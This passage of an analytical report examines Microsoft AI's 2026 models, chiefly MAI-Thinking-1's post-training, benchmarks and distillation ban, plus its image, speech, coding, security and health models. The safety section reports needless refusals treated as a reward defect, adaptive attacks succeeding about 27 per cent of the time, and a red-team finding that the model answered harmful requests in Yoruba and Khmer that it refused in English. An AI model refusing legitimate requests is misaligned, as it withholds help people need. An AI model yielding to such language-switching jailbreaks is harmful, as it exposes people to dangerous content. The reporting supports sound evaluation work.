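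These problems come from real projects, so they mostly avoid the weakness of ProcTHOR's generated houses, which prepared agents poorly for real houses. Microsoft relies more on generated material to train the model to use other tools, such as those for travel booking and stock control. Language models generated over 150 environments and 130,000 tasks, using invented personas for variety. Tülu 3's team had used personas in the same way, but Microsoft cites an earlier paper for the method. In Microsoft's own tests, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 72 on BFCL v3, which measures how well models call tools, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.

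Mixing science problems into the coding specialist's training made it more stable and improved its coding. Coding practice did not help or harm its performance in science.

### Safety and needless refusal in one reward

The helpfulness and safety specialist had to learn from judgements that simple programs can't make, so Microsoft trained a reward model on people's preferences and had other language models grade answers against written criteria. It used programs for the few things they can check, such as whether a reply has the requested number of sentences.

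Microsoft's safety training used harmful prompts, which call for a full or partial refusal, and borderline prompts, which sound sensitive but deserve an answer. Judge models grade each reply on whether it breaks Microsoft's policy, whether it refuses or helps to the expected degree, and whether its tone is right. For example, if a parent asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous for a child, a refusal would break no policy but would lose reward because the parent needed the information.

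Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) describes unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as "defects in the same reward construction". A reply that breaks the policy gets the lowest possible reward, however well written it is, whereas a needless refusal only reduces the score. Microsoft avoided averaging the grades because good style could then have made up for dangerous content. An audit found that the reward model had given at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8 per cent of the replies that broke the policy.

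Microsoft reports that, in its own tests, its model balanced safety and helpfulness better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight categories of harm. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies still succeeded 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 26.4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 25.1 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6 and 32.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The figures for the other companies' models include the effect of those companies' own safety filters.

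Microsoft's testers also tried more than 2,170 scenarios by hand during development. A separate Microsoft team and outside contractors found that the model answered requests in languages such as Yoruba and Khmer that it refused in English. More training closed much of that gap. But the first group did not test tool use, and the second did not run structured trials of dangerous capabilities, such as how much the model could help someone build a weapon. These are serious omissions for a model that Microsoft trained to act on computers.

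A new version also had to pass a safety threshold and do no worse than the last accepted release. Microsoft set the threshold by comparing the recipes it had tried in that cycle, so it reflected what the company could achieve at the time. If every recipe had the same weakness, a model with that weakness could still pass.

### Merging three specialists into one

Microsoft combined the specialists by fine-tuning one model on a selection of their answers. Science and contest programming supplied 56 per cent of the examples, agentic work 11 per cent, and helpfulness and safety 33 per cent. The helpfulness and safety examples made up only 2 per cent of the tokens, because the science examples contain such long reasoning. Microsoft found that the important balance was in the number of examples, and that the small share of tokens did no harm in practice.

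Farhadi and Hajishirzi's earlier papers combined models by averaging their weights or adding up task vectors. This takes less compute than fine-tuning, but it works only on models with the same architecture. Microsoft's base model grew from 66 layers to 78 between its last two generations, so averaging could not have transferred skills from one to the other. Fine-tuning on answers could, and it also let Microsoft discard badly written answers before the merged model learned from them.

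Thousands of steps of reinforcement learning may also have made the specialist models too different to average well. Microsoft does not report comparing averaging with its own method, so it is unclear how much the extra training helped.

Microsoft's final run of reinforcement learning focused on safety, style and reducing needless refusals. It still included some science and coding problems, because reasoning slowly got worse without them. Ai2 had the opposite problem with Olmo 3.1, where longer reinforcement learning made the model worse at chat.

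### Test results and early reception

Microsoft tested its own model and took most of the rival models' scores from the other companies' reports. SWE-Bench tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and SWE-Bench Pro is a harder version. Terminal-Bench measures how well a model completes tasks on the command line. All figures are percentages.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
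|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | not listed |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.5 | not listed | not listed | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 90.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | not listed | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 66.7 |

Microsoft's model scored 97.0 on AIME 2025, well above Olmo 3.1 Think's 78.1, but Microsoft had tracked that test throughout training. The model did almost as well on AIME 2026, which is better evidence because the contest took place after Microsoft had collected its web pages.

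In its launch post, Microsoft AI called MAI-Thinking-1 "toe-to-toe" with Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. That is fair, since the gap is about four problems out of 731, but Opus led by seven points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 19 on Terminal-Bench. The claim that MAI-Thinking-1 is among the strongest models of its size also needs qualifying. Kimi K2.6 scored higher on all seven tests for which Microsoft lists both models, and it belongs to the same family as Kimi K2, which is about as large as MAI-Thinking-1.

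Microsoft ran its own tests of Sonnet 4.6 on another set of benchmarks. MAI-Thinking-1 had its biggest lead on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions that Hajishirzi co-wrote, scoring 69 to Sonnet's 50. Training on similar instructions probably explains much of that lead. Microsoft trained its model partly with open-source checking programs, for which it cites the IFBench paper. Olmo 3.1 Think, which was trained on constraints from the same project, scored 68.1 with far fewer parameters than MAI-Thinking-1.

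For the human comparison, Microsoft chose 1,276 tasks in English, some written by experts and others taken from the logs of its Copilot assistant. Raters managed by Surge AI, a data-labelling company, compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6 in 49 per cent of comparisons, preferred Sonnet in 45 per cent and rated the rest as ties. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, MAI-Thinking-1's average lead was 0.07, with a margin of error of 0.06. Raters found its answers more concise and better in tone than Sonnet's, but no better in accuracy, completeness or following instructions. Against Opus 4.6, MAI-Thinking-1 won 43 per cent of comparisons and lost 52 per cent. Microsoft left this result out of its launch post.

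Early outside accounts relied on Microsoft's figures. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote on launch day that he could not yet try the model, which was open only to selected partners. jianyuh (2026), in notes on the technical report, was impressed by the development process as well as the scores. *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's website, described the model as strongest in mathematics in Microsoft's tests and behind other models in other areas. Microsoft opened a public preview on 12 August, so outside developers can now run their own comparisons.

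Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers of open-weight models have since released much stronger models than the ones in the table. As of December 2026, MAI-Thinking-1 is a capable mid-sized model that is well behind the leaders.

### How strict the ban on distillation is

Microsoft gives two main reasons for its ban. It argues that a model which imitates another is tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts badly to new situations, and that a company can't fully understand a model without knowing what shaped it. The second reason is also a selling point for businesses that worry about where training data came from. Microsoft offers no experiment to support the first, which would be hard to test without training the same base model both with and without imitation.

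The ban is narrower than it may appear. The model card, also by Microsoft AI, lists fine-tuning on "model-generated completions" as part of post-training. Those completions came from Microsoft's own specialists, which the ban allows. But Microsoft also used language models for many other jobs in post-training, and it doesn't name most of those models.

| Model | Main source of the answers it learned to imitate | Other help from language models |
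|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and existing collections | GPT-4o rated answers for DPO |
| Olmo 3 Think | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and other models | Qwen 3 32B graded chat replies |
| First Molmo | people, for descriptions of pictures | text-only models edited captions and wrote questions |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft's own specialists | mostly unnamed models wrote tasks and judged answers |

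If some of the unnamed judges came from other companies, their judgments would have shaped the model through its rewards, even though the model never copied their text. Microsoft could still truthfully say that the training involved no distillation in the usual sense, but the model would be less independent of other laboratories than the slogan "learned, not inherited" suggests.

Nobody would have predicted the ban from Hajishirzi's record, since her teams used outside models whenever they helped and published the results openly. Krishna and Farhadi's work on Molmo is a closer precedent, because that team refused to train on captions from proprietary vision models. But the team did so for scientific rather than commercial reasons, and Ai2 later relaxed the rule for MolmoWeb.

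Suleyman's public statements were a better guide. He had made self-sufficiency the team's aim in November 2025, four months before the three professors arrived. Microsoft had also built its pre-training data without model-written text, and almost certainly did most of that work before they joined.

### What the three could have contributed

The new hires had more opportunity to work on reinforcement learning than on the base model, but they probably did not design the whole process. The science specialist's training ran across several versions of the base model, using self-distillation to carry its progress from one to the next, so it must have begun before MAI-Base-1 was finished, and possibly before March.

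The references also support this. Microsoft AI cites mainly DeepSeek, DAPO and Mistral for GRPO and the changes to it. Ai2's post-training papers appear almost entirely in the part on helpfulness and safety, where it cites Tülu 3 on combining different kinds of reward, RewardBench on reward models and IFBench on checking whether instructions are followed. Hajishirzi's experience is most relevant to that part.

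The group may also have arrived early enough to work on this specialist's reward model, which Microsoft built from a post-trained version of MAI-Base-1. If that version came from the final generation of MAI-Base-1, Microsoft trained the reward model in the spring of 2026, around or after the time the group arrived. But Microsoft sometimes uses the same name for earlier generations, and neither the launch post nor the technical report credits any of the three with any of the work.

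## Microsoft's image, speech, coding and health models

Microsoft's announcements of its other models are much shorter than its report on MAI-Thinking-1. They mostly list test scores, speeds and prices, with little about training. This section therefore compares the models with the three researchers' earlier work mainly by what each model does and how Microsoft uses it.

| Models | Date (2026) | Use | Technical detail in the announcements | Closest earlier work |
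|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2, MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1 | offered to developers in April | pictures, transcripts, speech | test scores, speed | none; too early |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June | reasoning | full report | OLMo and Tülu (Hajishirzi) |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash, 1.1 | June; by September | coding | active parameters, 3-bit version | compact models (Farhadi), RLVR (Hajishirzi) |
| MAI-Image-2.5, 2.6, 2.7 | June; by September; November | making and editing pictures | rankings, speed | no close match |
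| MAI-Transcribe-1.5, 2 | June; by September | transcripts | error rates, speed | none |
| MAI-Voice-2, 2.1 | June; autumn | speech from text | languages, speed, outline of data | none |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, 1.1, 2 | July; autumn; November | finding security flaws | model family, test scores | compact models (Farhadi) |
| MAI Code 2, Code 2 Flash | November | coding | test scores, relative cost | as for Code-1-Flash; perhaps Molmo (Krishna) |

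The April models came out too soon to reflect the hires. *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry* (Suleyman, 2026) introduced MAI-Transcribe-1 on 2 April, ten days after GeekWire reported that the researchers were joining. Microsoft offered it alongside MAI-Image-2 and MAI-Voice-1 on Foundry, its platform for developers. Two months later, *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven more models. Microsoft already had earlier versions of its image, transcription and voice models, so much of the data and design for the June versions probably existed before March.

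Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) presented the latest group of models on 17 November. Microsoft's website still listed MAI-Thinking-1, released more than five months earlier, as its reasoning model. It also listed MAI Realtime 1, a model for spoken conversation.

### Speech and pictures

None of the three researchers is known for work on speech, which makes up a large part of Microsoft's range. Developers usually judge transcription by its word error rate:

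WER = (S + D + I) / N

*S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of added words, and *N* the number of words the speaker said. If a transcript of a 100-word message has three wrong words, one missing and one added, its error rate is 5 per cent. Microsoft AI's *Bringing Ode Poetry to life with MAI’s audio models* gives an error rate of 4.86 per cent on FLEURS, a public test in many languages, for the version of MAI-Transcribe then in use. Microsoft AI later reported an average error rate of 5.2 per cent for MAI-Transcribe-2, which covers 60 languages. April's model covered 25, and adding harder languages can raise the average even if the model improves.

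To train MAI-Voice, Microsoft built a large multilingual collection of speech and added studio recordings of voice actors. Ai2 had also recorded people talking, for PixMo, but the resemblance is superficial because Ai2 used only the speakers' words, to teach models about pictures.

The MAI-Image models generate and edit pictures, which Molmo can't do. Microsoft often cites their rank on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' outputs. On Arena's rating scale, a model that is *d* points ahead of another should win this share of comparisons:

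P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Microsoft reported that MAI-Image-2.6 was 79 points ahead of version 2.5, so people should prefer its pictures to the older model's about 61 per cent of the time. On 4 September it ranked second on Arena for both making and editing pictures. An image generator learns from pictures paired with text, so filters like DataComp's or detailed captions like PixMo's could have helped train it. Microsoft doesn't describe the training data in its announcements of the model, and the data can't be inferred from a ranking.

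### Small models for coding and security

MAI-Code-1-Flash is a clearer match for Farhadi's interest in compact models. It uses five billion parameters for each token, a seventh as many as MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft post-trained it inside the software of GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant where it would be used. In a July post credited only to the Superintelligence team, Microsoft AI reported that developers accepted the model's code about 10 per cent more often than code from GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. But Microsoft does not report assigning developers to models at random, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the difference in acceptance.

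The next version, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, can run on a developer's own computer with its weights compressed to three bits each. Three bits allow eight values per weight, compared with two for XNOR-Net's single bit. Microsoft reports that the compressed model codes about as well as the full-precision one on two tests, but doesn't give the scores in its announcement.

Microsoft recommends a device with more than 120 gigabytes of memory. If version 1.1 still uses five billion parameters per token, those parameters take up less than two gigabytes at three bits each, so most of the memory probably holds experts that aren't used for that token. The model therefore needs little computing for its size but far more memory than the phone-sized networks Rastegari and colleagues wanted. Users can download the compressed version, which is the closest the team has come to Ai2's open releases, but Microsoft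 announced no training data or code with it.

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash searches software for security flaws. Microsoft AI describes it as a compact model "derived from the MAI-Thinking-1 lineage". It works inside MDASH, a system of more than 100 agents, and Microsoft designed the model to handle up to 90 per cent of the system's tasks. MDASH sends the hardest tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Suppose the large model costs $1 per task and the small one $0.10 (both prices are invented). Sending nine tasks in ten to the small model reduces the average cost to 0.9 × $0.10 + 0.1 × $1 = $0.19. Microsoft reports a smaller saving of 50 per cent, but it compared the new system with a version of MDASH that already included a smaller OpenAI model.

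Farhadi's work with Kusupati on nested embeddings applied a similar principle, using more numbers only when a short embedding gave an uncertain result. But developers commonly send easy work to cheaper models, so the similarity is weak evidence of Farhadi's influence. The arrangement also leaves Microsoft dependent on OpenAI for the hardest security work.

Microsoft first reported that MDASH scored 96 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in large programs. That score counts any input that makes the program crash. In August Microsoft said the score was 86.3 per cent under a stricter rule, which requires the system to pick one input that triggers a known flaw. Both scores include GPT-5.4's work, so neither measures MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone.

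### Microsoft's figures on cost

Suleyman wrote in July that the new models often cut the cost of the processors that run them by 50 to 90 per cent. The table gives more detail on that claim and later ones, and all the figures are Microsoft's own.

| Model and product | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash in PowerPoint | GPT-Image-2 | up to 84% of processor cost |
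| MAI-Voice-2-Flash in Dynamics 365 call centres | not named | up to 89% of processor cost |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in MDASH | MDASH with OpenAI models only | 50% of cost |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in GitHub Copilot | MAI-Code-1-Flash | 75% of price |
| MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% of price |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | more than 98% of cost per task |

A figure with "up to" describes the best case. Prices are also an imperfect guide to efficiency, because Microsoft can cut a model's price without making it cheaper to run. Some of the savings come from hardware. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) reports a 1.4-fold gain in performance per watt when MAI models run on Maia 200, a chip Microsoft designed.

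The comparison with Opus depends on a temporary discount. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) compiles Microsoft's percentage scores on four coding tests.

| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6 | 78.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1 | 57.5 |
| Average | 63.2 | 65.3 |

MAI Code 2 cost $0.309 per task and Opus $6.306, but Microsoft is charging half price until 17 May 2027. At full price, MAI Code 2 would cost about 10 per cent as much as Opus. Microsoft also advertises it as having 98 per cent of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 40 per cent of the price. If OpenAI's price stays the same, MAI Code 2 would cost about 80 per cent as much as Sol once the discount ends, losing most of its price advantage.

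The average also hides Opus's lead of more than 14 points on SWE-Atlas. According to *MAI Code 2* (2026), a summary of the launch by the software directory TrustList, Microsoft acknowledges that it has not yet tuned the new coding models for scientific research or very long agent tasks. MAI Code 2 therefore looks like good value for everyday programming, but it can't replace the strongest models on every job.

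### Frontier Tuning

Frontier Tuning, Microsoft's way of adapting an MAI model to one customer, turns the customer's own workflows into a training environment. In Suleyman's account, the most valuable data is the record of how people and agents actually do a job, including the steps they take and the decisions they make. An insurance company, for example, might use it as follows:

1. The company records how its staff handle claims, including which files they open and what they check.
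2. Engineers turn these records into practice tasks, with the company's usual tools and a way to grade the result.
3. The model attempts each task several times, and reinforcement learning makes the actions in its better attempts more likely.
4. The company tests the new version on other claims. If it does better, it becomes the starting point for the next round.

Grading is probably the hardest part. A program can check whether a payment is within a policy's limit, but not whether a letter to a grieving customer is tactful. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that Foundry now lets experts rate and comment on an agent's recorded steps. These ratings could cover what programs can't check, but collecting them takes time.

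An environment built from a company's records should resemble the real job much more closely than ProcTHOR's generated houses resembled real ones. But the records cover only situations staff have already faced, and they include mistakes and detours like those in MolmoWeb's human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to avoid these if the grading rewards a better route.

Microsoft's best-documented example is its own model for Excel. The Superintelligence team made it by training MAI-Code-1-Flash further in an environment with spreadsheet tools and tasks. In June Suleyman wrote that the Excel model matched GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times more efficient. In July Microsoft AI reported that users rated the model's quality on a par with GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks. It can also run on Nvidia's older A100 chips. These results suggest that skills learned from code can carry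 over to spreadsheets. However, user feedback is not a blind test, and the July comparison leaves out uncommon tasks.

Evidence from outside customers is more limited. Microsoft AI quotes a scientist at Land O'Lakes, an American food company, who praised a custom model's style, efficiency and faithfulness to its sources. The quotation has no figures, and companies choose which testimonials to publish.

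Farhadi argued for specialised models in his August interview with GeekWire, and his former company Xnor.ai sold small models. But his best-known papers mostly took a different approach from Frontier Tuning. XNOR-Net and MatFormer reduced the computing needed for a task, while Frontier Tuning narrows the task until a small model can do it well. Xnor.ai's products are therefore a closer precedent for Frontier Tuning than his research is. Microsoft already had an Excel model and early customers for Frontier Tuning by 2 June, so it probably began the project before he arrived.

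Microsoft may not want a separate model for every program. According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026), the company developed that model further into MAI Work Flash, a single model that serves Microsoft 365 products and Fabric IQ.

### Health models

In June Suleyman also announced that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, would build a healthcare model together. It will draw on the clinic's expertise and on patient records with identifying details removed. The Mayo Clinic will own the model and use it first in its hospitals, where Microsoft expects it to help diagnose illness earlier and plan treatment. After validation, other organisations will be able to use it through Foundry. The announcement doesn't include the model's size, its base model, any test results or a release date.

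The project only partly fits Farhadi's preference for specialised models. Microsoft wants the model to cover the widest possible range of clinical reasoning, which may require a large model. The clinic's long-term records could be useful for reinforcement learning, since a program could compare a model's early diagnosis with what doctors found later. That reward would be less reliable than one based on checking a mathematics answer, because doctors can be wrong and don't test every patient for every disease.

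MAI-Transcribe-1.5 already transcribes speech in many languages for Dragon Copilot, a Microsoft product that the company says 170,000 medical providers use. In Microsoft's tests, the model halved errors in both transcription and language identification.

MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, coordinates other models and may not depend on any of Microsoft's own. The results Suleyman cited in November 2025 came about seven months before MAI-Thinking-1, so the system probably used other companies' models then. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented newer results in October, but they would be evidence of Microsoft's skill at training models only if the system ran on MAI models.

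### The vision gap

Krishna's work has the fewest clear counterparts in Microsoft's range. Microsoft mentioned a model called MAI-Vision-1 in October 2025, five months before it hired him, but published little about it. The MAI-Thinking-1 report promised more modalities (kinds of input and output). Suleyman called the June models "a multimodal ecosystem", but they were separate models for pictures, speech, code and reasoning, and he did not say that any of them could answer questions about a picture.

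The image editors take pictures as input. MAI-Image-2.6, for example, can put a person from one photograph next to a product from another, so it has to extract some information about what each photograph shows. But it returns a new picture, whereas Molmo returns text or the position of an object.

MAI Code 2 comes closer to Molmo. GitHub (2026) announced in November that the model has "vision support". Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) lists user interfaces among the model's strengths, so developers can probably show it a screenshot of a broken page and ask it to fix the problem. MAI Code 2 came out almost eight months after the news of the hires, which would have given Krishna time to contribute. But the leading models from other companies also read images, so this ability alone is weak evidence that he did.

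GitHub's notice doesn't mention pointing or video. If MAI Code 2 could return the exact position of a button or follow an object through a video, it would resemble Molmo much more closely. Pointing would help a coding agent click through a web page it had just built to check that it worked. If Microsoft reported training the model on people's spoken descriptions of pictures, that would be even stronger evidence, because few other teams have collected such data.

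At the same event Microsoft released Decision-1.1, which makes quick choices for other software, such as which department should receive an email. It also gives a confidence level so that the software can refer doubtful cases elsewhere. According to Dotson, Microsoft built the new version on Google's Gemma 4, which added the ability to analyse images.
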